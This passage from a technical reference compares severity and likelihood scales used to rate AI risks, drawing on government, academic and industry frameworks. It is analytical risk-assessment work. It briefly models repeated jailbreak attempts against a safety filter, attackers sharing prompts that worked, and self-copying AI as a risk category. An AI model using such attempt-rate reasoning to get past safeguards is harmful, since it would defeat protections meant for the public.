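The pilot testers were right that $10 billion did not fit the scale. At a constant rate of $1 million per death, catastrophic losses would begin at $1 trillion, so even the final threshold is low. The comparable figure in MIL-STD-882E is $10 million per death. An organisation can calculate the dollars per death implied by its own scale in a few minutes, and should be ready to defend the result in public.

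Rows with less dramatic harms have the same problem. Widespread misinformation campaigns are rated only "minor", the same rating as a $10,000 loss. The researchers ask how many deaths are equivalent to systematic voter suppression and call such judgments difficult, but their scale equates it with between 1 and 99 deaths.

The discrimination column has no numbers. If a large employer's hiring software regularly rejects qualified women, two raters could both follow the rubric and still disagree, because one could call the discrimination "systemic", which counts as minor, and the other could call it "institutionalized", which counts as substantial.

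According to the researchers, better anchors would require a separate expert study of the scale. A company that rates one product has an easier task because its scale needs to cover fewer kinds of harm. It could show people two entries from the same row and ask which is worse. If nearly everyone chooses the same one, the entries belong in different rows. The company should include people whom the system could harm, since they may judge a wrongful arrest or a leaked diagnosis differently from its engineers.

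The names of the levels do not make the scales comparable either. A "catastrophic" harm begins at one death in MIL-STD-882E, at more than 1 million deaths in the MIT and Queensland rubric, and at 800 million in a forecasting tournament that the MIT and Queensland researchers compare with their own study.

### Levels described only in words

The Australian government avoids exchange rates by describing each kind of risk separately. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table* accompanies the government's five-by-five matrix for AI and has five severity levels for each of eight kinds of risk. The agency's descriptions of two of them, in shortened form, are:

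| Level | Unfair discrimination | Damage to the government's reputation |
|---|---|---|
| **Insignificant** | Virtually no discernible effect | Isolated issues, quickly explained |
| **Minor** | Affects a small number of individuals | Brief public concern |
| **Moderate** | Noticeable harm to certain people or groups | Moderate public dissatisfaction |
| **Major** | Major, tangible harm to several communities | Widespread criticism and high-profile negative stories |
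| **Severe** | Severe harm across much of the population | Profound distrust; the minister loses confidence in the agency |

A rater worried about discrimination can compare the case with descriptions of discrimination instead of deaths or dollars. However, all eight kinds of risk use the same matrix, so the equivalence problem remains. A minister's loss of confidence in an agency gets the same severity level as pervasive discrimination against vulnerable groups. An agency that fears embarrassment could give its own reputation the same priority as the public's safety.

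The descriptions contain no numerical thresholds. A moderate privacy breach involves "moderate amounts of sensitive data", which gives a rater very little guidance. In experiments, people interpreted likelihood words very differently, and there is no reason to expect them to agree more about "limited" or "significant" harm. The agency calls its examples illustrative, so departments are free to add their own figures.

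Many descriptions also include the government's response. The description of a minor privacy breach, for example, says that staff take "swift actions" to secure the data. Before a system is in use, raters can only guess how fast staff will react, and an optimistic guess lowers the severity. The rating then describes residual risk, even if the form presents it as the risk before safeguards. The highest privacy level refers to a "significant potential" to expose people's information, which brings likelihood into the severity rating even though the matrix already counts it on its other axis.

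### Taking the highest level or adding the harms up

A drawback of taking the highest level, as the MIT and Queensland researchers do, is that a system with one substantial harm gets the same rating as a system with ten. This loses less information when the scale's levels are wide. If the ten harms are equally large and can be expressed in dollars, together they are ten times as large as any one of them. The middle levels of the rubric's financial scale each cover a hundredfold range, so a tenfold increase covers only half a level. With tenfold levels it would cover a full level, and the rule would be harder to justify.

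A worse drawback of adding scores is that a good result in one area can hide a bad one in another. The law professor Mantelero (2024) makes this criticism of the Canadian government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which adds points for many features of a project, in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*. By his count, effects on fundamental rights can contribute at most 20 of the 126 points for raw impact, while data management can contribute 44. A system with the worst possible effect on rights could therefore get only 16% of the maximum score.

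Under the highest-level rule, each extra kind of harm gives a risk another way to reach the top severity level. If a risk has an independent 1% chance of being catastrophic for each of ten kinds of harm, the chance that it is catastrophic for at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Real harms are rarely independent, which makes the effect smaller, but a company that adds kinds of harm to its scale should still expect higher ratings.

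Under this rule, the rating also doesn't show which harm decided it. The MIT and Queensland researchers concede that some experts may have focused on financial loss because it is easy to quantify, and that experts may have imagined different ways a risk could reach the same severity level. Two experts could both call a risk catastrophic, one thinking of a market crash and the other of a pandemic. Recording the kind of harm beside the level would solve this with almost no extra work.

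*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) modifies a method from nuclear power and aerospace. Its six harm severity levels run from "marginal but non-trivial" to "globally catastrophic" and cover several dimensions, including deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. Assessors give each scenario a risk level based on its severity and likelihood. They take the highest risk level only after rating every scenario, so that an average doesn't hide the worst one.

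This order is better for a risk matrix. Suppose a medicines chatbot could in rare cases cause a death and is almost certain to cause moderate privacy breaches. On the five-by-five matrix in the first section of this reference, Rare/Extreme and Almost certain/Moderate are both "high". A rater who first picks the highest severity and then the highest likelihood would get Almost certain/Extreme, which is "very high", although neither harm is both almost certain and extreme.

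Wisakanto and colleagues also warn that a single figure for a whole AI system loses critical information. Their report card includes an overall maximum, but it also shows separate results for six kinds of damage to society, such as the failure of critical infrastructure and the breakdown of governance. Readers can then see whether two systems with the same maximum are dangerous in the same way.

### How many people a harm affects

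Some scales build the number of people into each level, as the MIT and Queensland rubric does for deaths and privacy breaches. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI, proposed a separate score to the Council of Europe. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, give the gravity of a harm 1 to 4 points and add 0.5 to 2 points for the number of people affected. The sums are:

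| Gravity of the harm | Up to 10,000 people | 10,001 to 100,000 | 100,001 to 1 million | Over 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophic**, such as loss of life or irreversible injury | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| **Critical**: significant and enduring damage to dignity, autonomy or integrity | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| **Serious**: temporary damage of the same kinds | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| **Moderate or minor**: no such damage | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

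Each step up in gravity adds one point to the score, and so does a hundredfold increase in the number of people affected. A system that could kill someone therefore always scores higher than one that could do only temporary damage, however many people the second system affects. A system that could do enduring damage can outrank a potentially deadly one, but only if the first affects more than a million people and the second affects no more than 10,000. Leslie and colleagues intended this order, treating gravity as essential and the number of people as supplementary.

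The final index is the severity score plus a likelihood score from 1 to 4. A total of 5 or less is low risk, 5.5 to 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and anything above that is very high. An unlikely but fatal error is a moderate risk in a system that affects 5,000 people (4.5 + 1 = 5.5) and a high risk in one that affects 2 million (6 + 1 = 7). Mantelero objects that severity can contribute up to 6 points and likelihood only 4, with no explanation for the ratio. Leslie and colleagues cite United Nations guidance that makes severity the predominant factor in human-rights risk, which supports giving severity more weight but does not justify this particular ratio.

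More seriously, the score counts everyone the system affects, including people it doesn't harm. A medicines chatbot with 2 million users gets the full 2 points even if the worst realistic outcome is the death of one child. If the company also rates the likelihood of at least one death among all its users, a larger user base raises both scores. A company should count users on only one axis. If likelihood is per year for the whole deployment, severity should include only the people a single event would harm.

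Mantelero would replace absolute numbers of people affected with percentages. He imagines a health service's AI system that discriminates against people with a rare disease, which only 5,000 people have. The Turing Institute's proposal gives this harm the lowest score for the number of people affected, although the system affects everyone in the group. His own method counts the share of the group affected as "exposure", which is part of likelihood.

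Percentages can also mislead, because they can make harm to many people look small. A rota program that harms all 50 employees of a small firm affects 100% of them, while a credit system that wrongly rejects 5% of 10 million applicants harms 500,000 people. Since either number alone can hide a serious harm, a rating form should have room for both the percentage and the count.

### Whether anyone can undo the harm

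Mantelero determines severity from two factors. The first is the gravity of the damage to a person's rights, including how vulnerable the person is. The second is the effort needed to overcome the damage and reverse its effects. For example, a wrongly suspended bank account and a leaked medical diagnosis may cause similar distress on the first day. The leak is harder to reverse because the bank can restore the account, but nobody can make the patient's colleagues forget the diagnosis.

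Raters give each factor one of four levels, from low to very high. This produces 16 combinations, which are grouped by colour into four levels of severity. Mantelero prefers four levels to five partly because raters then have no middle level to choose out of caution.

He criticises the Turing Institute's proposal for tying duration to gravity. It treats catastrophic harms as irreversible, critical ones as enduring and serious ones as temporary, so a serious but irreversible harm, such as the leaked diagnosis, does not properly fit any level. Leslie and colleagues do plan to consider whether a harm can be remedied, but only in a later phase, when the people affected take part in the assessment. Until then, the score may understate harms that are moderate at first but permanent.

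Mantelero also describes the reverse case, in which a companion robot uses discriminatory language in a classroom and the teacher steps in. The insult violates a right, but the teacher can correct it on the spot, so his method gives it a low score for effort. The effort is greater if the robot is alone with the children.

The weakness of Mantelero's matrix is that his article names its levels but does not describe them, and refers readers to an earlier book for the full set of matrices. He wants experts to judge gravity from court decisions and adapt the matrix to each case. This suits a legal assessment of one system but makes systems hard to compare, because two teams may have used different matrices.

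The scales also disagree widely about a single irreversible harm. Suppose a chatbot's wrong dose kills one child:

| Scale | Severity of one child's death |
|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Catastrophic, the highest of four categories |
| Leslie and colleagues | Catastrophic gravity, the highest of four levels, plus points for the number of people affected |
| Mantelero | Very high gravity and very high effort, the top of both scales |
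| Digital Transformation Agency | Unclear, because no description mentions a death; probably "major", the fourth of five |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Substantial, the third of five |

The MIT and Queensland researchers needed severity levels above a single death because they were comparing risks to the whole world, including human extinction. A company that used their rubric for one medicines chatbot would rate 1 death and 99 deaths at the same level, and might never use the top level.

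### Slow and diffuse harms

A poisoning can be tied to a particular person and day, but no single event marks the harm if parents gradually stop consulting pharmacists because a chatbot is quicker. The MIT and Queensland researchers suspect that their experts could picture the thresholds more easily for security-related harms than for gradual social and economic change, and that this may have skewed the ratings.

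Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but only twentieth by severity. The researchers suggest that the severity rubric may leave out some of what worried people. They also suggest that people may worry more about risks outside their own field, which could explain the gap because experts rated severity only for risks they knew about.

Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to trace how small harms grow. In their example, an AI system makes slightly biased medical diagnoses. The errors accumulate with use, spread as other hospitals adopt similar models, and then become harder to correct as doctors adapt their routines to the software. An assessor who rated only one diagnosis would see a minor error and miss the damage to the health of an entire group.

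The period over which harm accumulates is difficult to choose. Leslie and colleagues recommend an oversight board and a full human-rights assessment for certain large projects whose effects could last ten years or more. Mantelero doubts that such long periods suit a technology that changes so fast. He adds that the duration of a harm varies from person to person, since the consequences of being refused medical care depend heavily on whether it was a consultation or an operation and on whether the patient is young or old. For a company, a fixed period such as five years is a reasonable compromise if the rating form states it.

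Rating a diffuse harm also requires a baseline to compare it with. An expert on the MIT and Queensland panel described a formula that estimates kidney function from a statistical model. Some versions overestimate kidney function in certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants, and the expert supposed that dozens to hundreds might die each year as a result. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance would not cover. The deaths alone would count as substantial or severe harm, but the harm could be much smaller when compared with what would have happened without the formula. The expert complained that the survey did not make clear whether to rate the total harm or the difference.

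A severity scale should specify whether raters score a system's total harm or the difference between its harm and that of the alternative. Otherwise, raters who agree on all the facts will choose different levels. The total shows whether the system needs repair, and the difference shows whether to withdraw it.

A team can make slow harms easier to rate by tying the severity levels to something it can measure repeatedly. For the medicines chatbot, this could be the share of parents who give a dose without checking the label or asking a pharmacist. A rise from 10% to 40% over two years would then have its own severity level, even if no child had yet been harmed.

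### Ranking rights violations beside money

Organisations have limited time and staff, so they have to decide whether to investigate a biased hiring tool or a costly billing error first. If the severity scale leaves out rights, somebody will still make that choice, but without writing down the reasons. A scale based only on money would also rate many rights violations as trivial, because a rejected applicant may have little measurable financial loss. The MIT and Queensland researchers accepted an imperfect rubric because they could not otherwise have compared such different risks.

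Courts also award money for violations of rights. Mantelero cites research on awards for non-financial damage under the European Convention on Human Rights. These awards show that judges can rank violations by gravity. But they compensate for a wrong that has already happened, and nobody can pay them in advance for permission to discriminate.

Mantelero's main objection is that the law treats each right independently. A credit-scoring system that discriminates does not become acceptable because it protects personal data well. He would rate every affected right separately and show the results side by side on a chart. Rights can still give way to other rights or to important competing interests, but lawyers weigh these after rating the damage, so the benefits don't reduce the rating. Cost savings alone don't justify intruding on a right. In one of his examples, tracking drivers in real time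 makes traffic management cheaper, but this doesn't make the tracking less intrusive.

Leslie and colleagues agree that nobody can reduce human-rights risks to a calculation of costs and benefits, and that human rights have no fixed order of importance, but their scoring system produces one. In their sample report, discrimination and making people unsure whether they are talking to a computer each get 3 points for gravity, so the two receive the same rating if they are equally likely and affect the same number of people. Many people who have experienced discrimination would dispute that the two are equally serious, so a scale limited to rights still has the equivalence problem.

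The objections are strongest when an organisation adds the harms up or uses the rating to decide what is acceptable. Taking the highest level instead of a sum solves the first problem, because a low financial loss then can't offset a serious violation. Deciding what is acceptable requires a separate step. A company may rate a billing error and a biased hiring tool at the same level and investigate both in the same week. It could then reasonably leave the billing error alone if fixing it would cost more than the error does. It could not use that argument for the hiring tool, because applicants have a right to equal treatment whatever the repair costs.

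## Likelihood scales written for AI systems

Raters need to know what a likelihood scale counts before they can choose a level. The same hiring software is far more likely to wrongly reject someone during a year if it handles fifty million applications than if it handles fifty, even though the harm to a wrongly rejected applicant is the same.

### How the exposure unit decides the level

Suppose the medicines chatbot gives a dangerous dose in one in a million conversations and has ten million conversations a day. The expected number of dangerous answers is 10,000,000 × 0.000001, or ten a day. As with the AI catalogue's sample scale, counting per day instead of per conversation can move the rating from the lowest level to the highest.

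The chance of at least one dangerous answer follows from the chance of none. If *p* is the probability of failure in one conversation, that conversation goes well with probability 1 − *p*. If the conversations are independent, all *N* of them go well with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

The table applies this formula to the chatbot, with *p* at one in a million throughout.

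| Exposure unit | Conversations | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| One frequent user for a year | 500 | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
| A pilot project | 50,000 | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| A hospital group for a year | 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| Everybody for a day | 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

When the expected number of failures is far below one, it almost equals the probability of at least one failure, so a rater can estimate that probability by multiplying *N* by *p*. With one expected failure, the probability is only 63%. As the expected number rises further, the probability becomes uninformative because it stays near 100% whether the chatbot fails ten times a day or ten thousand times. A scale for frequent failures should therefore use events per year.

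The formula also gives the failure rate needed to meet a target. At ten million conversations a day, or 3.65 billion a year, the company would need a failure rate of about one in 360 billion conversations to keep the yearly chance of even one dangerous answer below 1%. That rate is far too low for any practical test to confirm.

### Failures that come together

The independence assumption fails when one cause can affect many conversations. Suppose each new version of the chatbot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a fault that makes it give a dangerous dose in one conversation in a thousand. Versions without the fault never give one. The average probability per conversation is still one in a million, and the expected number of dangerous answers is still ten a day.

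The pattern of harm is different, however. The chance of any dangerous answers on a given day falls from nearly 100% to 0.1%, but if the version is faulty, there will be about 10,000 of them. The rater should then count per version released, and the severity level has to describe thousands of wrong doses instead of one. With twenty releases a year, the chance of at least one faulty version is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. This calculation assumes that the versions fail independently, which is doubtful if they share training data.

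Copies of one model also tend to fail together, as the comparison with flight computers showed. Failures can also cluster when many users ask about the same thing at once. If a news report about a recalled painkiller prompts thousands of parents to ask the chatbot the same question, a model that gets it wrong may mislead most of them in one evening.

A new version of a system can also make the old failure rate obsolete. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) tells government agencies to revise their earlier answers when a project's data sources, functions or user groups change. A likelihood rating should therefore state the version it covers and the intended users.

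### Deliberate misuse

The formula is least reliable for deliberate misuse, because attackers learn from failed attempts. Suppose a filter stops all but one in 10,000 attempts to get instructions for making a poison. An attacker whose software makes 50,000 independent attempts has a 99.3% chance of at least one success. If the attacker then publishes the wording that worked, other people may succeed on their first try, and the original failure rate no longer applies.

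For misuse, a better exposure unit is one capable attacker over one year. The rater estimates how many such attackers there are and how likely each is to cause the harm. Both figures can change while the model stays the same, for example if attackers gain skills or their tools become cheaper. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review of twelve AI companies' frameworks, scored ten of them at 10% or less for monitoring such outside changes.

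### Nine levels with tenfold steps

Wisakanto and colleagues provide one of the few detailed likelihood scales written for AI. It has nine levels, numbered 0 to 8, and each level above 0 covers a tenfold range of probability. The assessor combines the likelihood level with one of six severity levels to get a risk level from 0 to 9. The table shows the risk levels for likelihood levels 1 to 8 and labels each severity level with its minimum number of deaths.

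| Likelihood level | Probability | 1 death | 20 deaths | 700 deaths | 40,000 deaths | 3.5 million deaths | 500 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8** | 1 in 10 to 1 in 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| **7** | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| **6** | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| **5** | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| **4** | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
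| **3** | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| **2** | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| **1** | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The risk levels follow expected loss fairly closely. Multiplying the lowest probability in each cell by its minimum number of deaths gives between 0.01 and 0.4 expected deaths for the cells rated 4, between 5 and 350 for those rated 6, and at least 350,000 for those rated 9. The table therefore gives severity little weight beyond its effect on expected loss. An organisation that wants to be especially careful about catastrophes would have to raise the ratings on the right of the table.

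The probability refers to harm of the chosen severity within a period the assessors set at the start, such as one year or five. The assessors also record which version they assessed and whether the rating covers one build or a whole series of models. These rules settle most questions about exposure, but a note to the published scale is inconsistent with them because it describes "1 in 10" as a 10% probability *per attempt*. For a system that people use millions of times, the per-attempt and per-period readings can lead to very different likelihood levels.

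To estimate the likelihood of a complicated scenario, assessors break it into steps:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

In an example with invented figures, a model has a 50% chance of being able to help significantly with a certain attack. If it can, there is a 2% chance that somebody will use it for such an attack within a year, and a 5% chance that the attack would kill between 20 and 700 people. The probability of an attack with that death toll within the year is therefore 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.05%, which is likelihood level 5 and risk level 3. If the 2% could be ten times too high or too low, the likelihood ranges from level 4 to level 6 and the risk from level 2 to level 4.

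A developer has to estimate each later probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. If it used the general rate of successful attacks for the last step, it would miss the possibility that the model's help makes success more likely.

The scale also has a large gap near the bottom. Level 1 ends at one in 100 million, but level 0 starts below one in a trillion, so a probability of one in a billion has no level. For a harm that would kill at least 3.5 million people, the risk level is 4 at likelihood level 1 and 0 at likelihood level 0. So two raters who agree that the probability is one in a billion could give risk ratings four levels apart if one rounds up and the other rounds down. Extending level 1 down to one in a trillion would close the gap, but adding more tenfold levels would be more consistent.

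### Checking the everyday examples

People find it hard to picture one chance in 10,000, so Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate their levels with dice, coins, poker and sport. Seven of the examples need only arithmetic to check, assuming fair dice and coins and five-card poker hands:

| Example | Published level | Actual probability | Correct level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A six on one die | 8 | 1 in 6 | 8 |
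| Seven heads in a row | 7 | 1 in 128 | 6 |
| A double six three times in a row | 6 | 1 in 46,656 | 4 |
| A straight flush | 5 | About 1 in 72,000 | 4 |
| Four of a kind | 4 | 1 in 4,165 | 5 |
| A royal flush | 3 | 1 in 649,740 | 3 |
| Twenty heads in a row | 2 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 2 |

Four of the seven examples are at the wrong level. The straight flush and four of a kind appear to be swapped. Six heads in a row (1 in 64) would be a correct example for level 7, and three sixes on three dice (1 in 216) would suit level 6.

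The mistakes matter because the examples are meant to help raters choose a level. A rater who judges a scenario about as likely as three double sixes in a row would choose level 6 instead of level 4. If the scenario would kill 40,000 people, its risk level would be 6 instead of 4. The mistakes don't affect the numerical ranges, so raters should use the ranges whenever an example conflicts with them.

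The scales are part of a spreadsheet that was still in early testing in August 2025. At that time the project's website, PRA for AI, listed version 0.9.1-alpha, released in November 2024, as current. An organisation that adopts the spreadsheet should check the examples in its own copy.

Even correct examples use different units of exposure. The probability of a dice result is per roll, while that of a lightning strike is per year. An AI company could write more useful examples from its own records, such as "about as often as our service fails for more than an hour".

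### The Australian government's likelihood levels

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence rating advice*, written for the pilot version of Australia's AI assessment, has five likelihood levels. The last column shows where each level falls on the scale by Wisakanto and colleagues.

| Level | Probability | Level on the nine-level scale |
|---|---|---|
| **Almost certain** | 91% and above | 8 |
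| **Likely** | 61–90% | 8 |
| **Possible** | 31–60% | 8 |
| **Unlikely** | 5–30% | 7 or 8 |
| **Rare** | Under 5% | 7 or lower |

The Australian levels distinguish finely between probable events but put all improbable ones in a single level, "rare". A risk that rises from the bottom of "possible" to certainty becomes only about three times as likely, while one "rare" risk can be a million times as likely as another. The agency's matrix came close to ranking risks consistently when each level was ten times the one below, but its likelihood levels are not spaced that way.

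Most serious AI harms would count as "rare" on this scale. In the *Risk assessment for use of AI* matrix, a rare but severe harm is a medium risk, whether its probability is 4% or one in a billion. A rare harm of moderate severity is a low risk.

Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment*, an official may recommend skipping the full assessment if every risk is rated low. Suppose a hundred government projects each have a 4% chance of causing noticeable discrimination, which counts as moderate harm. If their other risks are also low, all hundred could skip the full assessment, although on average about four would cause such discrimination.

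The scale measures likelihood over the "foreseeable future", which the agency does not define. One official might take this to mean the next budget year and another the lifetime of the system. A harm with a 4% chance of occurring each year is "rare" over one year but "unlikely" over five, because its probability rises to about 18%. If the harm would be severe, using the longer period raises its risk rating from medium to high.

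The number of users can have an even larger effect. In the earlier example, the chatbot has a 4.9% chance of giving at least one dangerous answer during a pilot with 50,000 conversations, so the event is "rare". If the agency expands the service to a million conversations, the chance rises to 63% and the event becomes "likely", although the model is no less accurate. An agency should therefore rate the expanded service before approving it.

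The two versions of the Australian assessment also treat safeguards differently. In the pilot version, officials took existing and planned controls into account. Under the December 2025 guidance, they rate the risk with only baseline controls in place, before the agency adds new ones. An agency that compares an old rating with a new one could mistake this change of method for a change in the risk.

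### NVIDIA's score from 1 to 64

The developer score that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, publish the points behind the formula:

| Part of the formula | Factor | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Frequency | Very low 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Severity | Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
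| Severity | Speed of onset | Gradual 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
| Observability | Detectability | Easy 0.5, hard 1, latent fault 2 |
| Observability | Predictability | Localized 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

Engineers add the two severity factors, add the two observability factors, and then multiply the two sums and the frequency together. Possible scores range from 1 (1 × 1 × 1) to 64 (4 × 4 × 4).

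The frequency levels have no percentages, exposure unit or period. They also have little influence on the score, because all else being equal, a failure that happens in every conversation gets at most four times the score of one that happens once in a billion.

Severity depends on how long a harm lasts and how quickly it begins, but not on how bad it is. Permanently and instantly losing a holiday photograph gets the same 4 points as an instant death. As a result, trivial errors can rank above fatal ones. Suppose the medicines chatbot very rarely gives a fatal dose, and the error is hard to detect and occurs at random. The harm is permanent and begins rapidly, so the score is 1 × (2 + 1) × (1 + 2) = 9. Frequent spelling mistakes that readers easily notice could score 4 × (0.5 + 2) × (0.5 + 1) = 15, so the company would prioritize them.

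Simkin and colleagues define the third part of the formula as whether people can control or detect the hazard, but they award no points for control. Detection also affects likelihood or severity when it allows someone to intervene, so a separate factor could count the same safeguard twice. Rating controllability as part of likelihood, as the car standard does, would be clearer.

The worked example also gives disinformation an initial score of 49, which is an error. The formula cannot produce 49 because each sum can only be 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4, so the highest possible score below 64 is 48. The example then reduces the score to 5 by applying three controls: blocking harmful prompts, limiting the rate of use and adding a hidden watermark. The score could fall from 48 to 5 only if blocking prompts reduced the frequency from the highest level to the lowest. Simkin and colleagues give no evidence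 for such a large effect.

Simkin and colleagues consider the relative sizes of different risks more useful than the exact size of any one risk. Aiming for relative sizes is reasonable for an internal tool, but the spelling example shows that the score can misstate those too.

NVIDIA also uses a simpler rating from 1 to 5 that doesn't include likelihood. It is the highest of three ratings, for a model's intended use, capabilities and autonomy. A level 5 product needs approval from an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee, and a level 4 product needs approval from the head of the business unit. Like the software control categories in MIL-STD-882E, this rating determines how much scrutiny a product gets before anyone estimates how often it will fail. It works better for that purpose than the 64-point score does for ranking.

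### What the EU code requires

Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, the code's term for the most serious large-scale risks from general-purpose models. They may express the estimate in words, numbers or both. One of the code's examples is a matrix entry of "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", and another gives a percentage range for probability and a range in euros for damage.

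The code does not define "unlikely" or set an exposure unit for the estimate. But signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art" estimation methods, so the EU's AI Office, which receives their reports, has reason to ask what a signatory means by such a word. A signatory could avoid the question by reporting a numerical range and the period it covers.

The code is more specific about what an estimate must take into account. Companies must test the model, analyse how it could lead to harm, and consider serious incidents and near misses. They also gather information that does not depend on the model, from sources such as incident databases, forecasts and expert interviews. CSET, the technology policy centre at Georgetown University, stresses that these steps should inform one another, so that a scenario for how harm might occur helps determine which tests the company runs.

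Each company must include its risk estimates in a report to the AI Office before it puts the model on the market. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls risk modelling and estimation a major advance over developers' existing practice. The article says the estimates quantify probability and severity, but the code also accepts purely verbal estimates, so the size of the advance depends on how companies comply.

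Acceptability is a separate judgment under the code, so a probability estimate need not determine whether a company releases its model. The company may include risk estimates when it defines its capability tiers but does not have to. Its safety margin must allow for factors such as later improvements in capability, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and users who get around the safeguards. All three could make harm more likely than originally estimated.

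### Thresholds without a likelihood

Most large developers had frameworks based on capability or harm thresholds before the code took effect. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), the versions in use at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in November 2025 were dated between April and September of that year.

A harm threshold describes an outcome a company wants to prevent. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's threshold for certain kinds of misuse was more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Meta described catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams, in words rather than numbers.

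A capability threshold is a level of model capability at which the company must add safeguards or stop. One of OpenAI's thresholds concerned AI that speeds up AI research. A model would reach it if, for several months, it made a full generation of improvement possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

Neither kind of threshold includes the probability of harm that the company is willing to accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that none of the twelve companies combined severity and probability in a stated risk tolerance. Cohere rated the likelihood and severity of some harms from low to very high, but it excluded nuclear risks and AI systems that copy themselves, partly because it considered research on their likelihood immature. A lack of evidence about likelihood is a poor reason to leave a risk out, because it does not show that the likelihood is low.

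Some companies also measure risk relative to what is already available. Anthropic and OpenAI allowed themselves to consider competitors' safeguards, reasoning that a model adds little risk if similar models with weaker safeguards are already on the market. The *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes the choice of baseline as an open question. A company that compares itself with its competitors can keep the same threshold while the total risk from all their models grows.

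### Whether developers should leave likelihood out

The best reason to leave likelihood out is that developers can measure capabilities now, while nobody has a record of how often AI causes a catastrophe. For example, a team can test whether a model helps novices with steps towards a biological weapon, but the yearly probability of an attack also depends on the attackers. An estimate based on guesses about them could look far more reliable than it is.

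Likelihood estimates can also delay action. If a company had to show that an attack was probable before adding safeguards, it might wait until an actual attack provided the evidence. With a capability threshold, the company can decide in advance what it will do when a system reaches the threshold, then check whether one has. This is a strong argument for acting on capability alone when the harm would be irreversible.

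Advocates of risk modelling reply that companies make a judgement about likelihood anyway. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that a company without a stated tolerance still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot easily examine that choice. A stated tolerance would also make it obvious when the company weakened its standards.

Suppose two companies promise to prevent attacks that kill a thousand people. One company's safeguards leave a 1% chance of such an attack each year, and the other's leave a one-in-a-million chance. Their expected deaths are 10 and 0.001 a year, but their published thresholds could be identical.

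Capability thresholds also do not account for exposure. A model that can help with an attack reaches the same threshold whether it is used by fifty approved laboratories or a hundred million members of the public. The developer may respond by restricting access, but it cannot show how much this reduces the risk without an estimate of likelihood.

The reviewers want companies to set numerical targets for safeguards, but found none that did so for safeguards against misuse. One of their examples is a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. This target is measurable but would be weak if it applied to each attempt. At exactly 1%, an attacker making 300 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Like a likelihood level, the target needs an exposure unit, such as "a skilled attacker working for one week".

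Developers can accept the objection and still keep capability thresholds. They can use a threshold to decide when safeguards are necessary and a likelihood estimate to judge whether those safeguards are sufficient. An estimate that spans several likelihood levels may be too uncertain to justify a release, but a regulator can learn more from it than from a threshold with no likelihood estimate.

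## Documented evidence as the basis for a rating

A rating rests on documented evidence when it is based on records that other people can inspect, such as test results, incident reports and usage logs. Suppose an engineer rates a dangerous answer from the medicines chatbot "unlikely" because she has the results of 10,000 test conversations. A reviewer who doubts her rating can read the transcripts and run the test again. If a colleague gives the same rating because he has worked with chatbots for ten years, that rating is expert opinion, based on his own judgement. He may well be right, but a reviewer who doubts him can only ask for his reasons or find another expert.

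### Where judgement enters the record

Using documented evidence still requires some expert opinion, because somebody has to decide whether a record applies to the system being rated. An engineer's test of a chatbot might consist of questions in English about medicine doses for adults, while many of the chatbot's users ask in Spanish about doses for infants. The company may also have updated the model since the test. If the engineer thinks the test still applies, that is an expert opinion about a documented result, and the rating form should record it as one.

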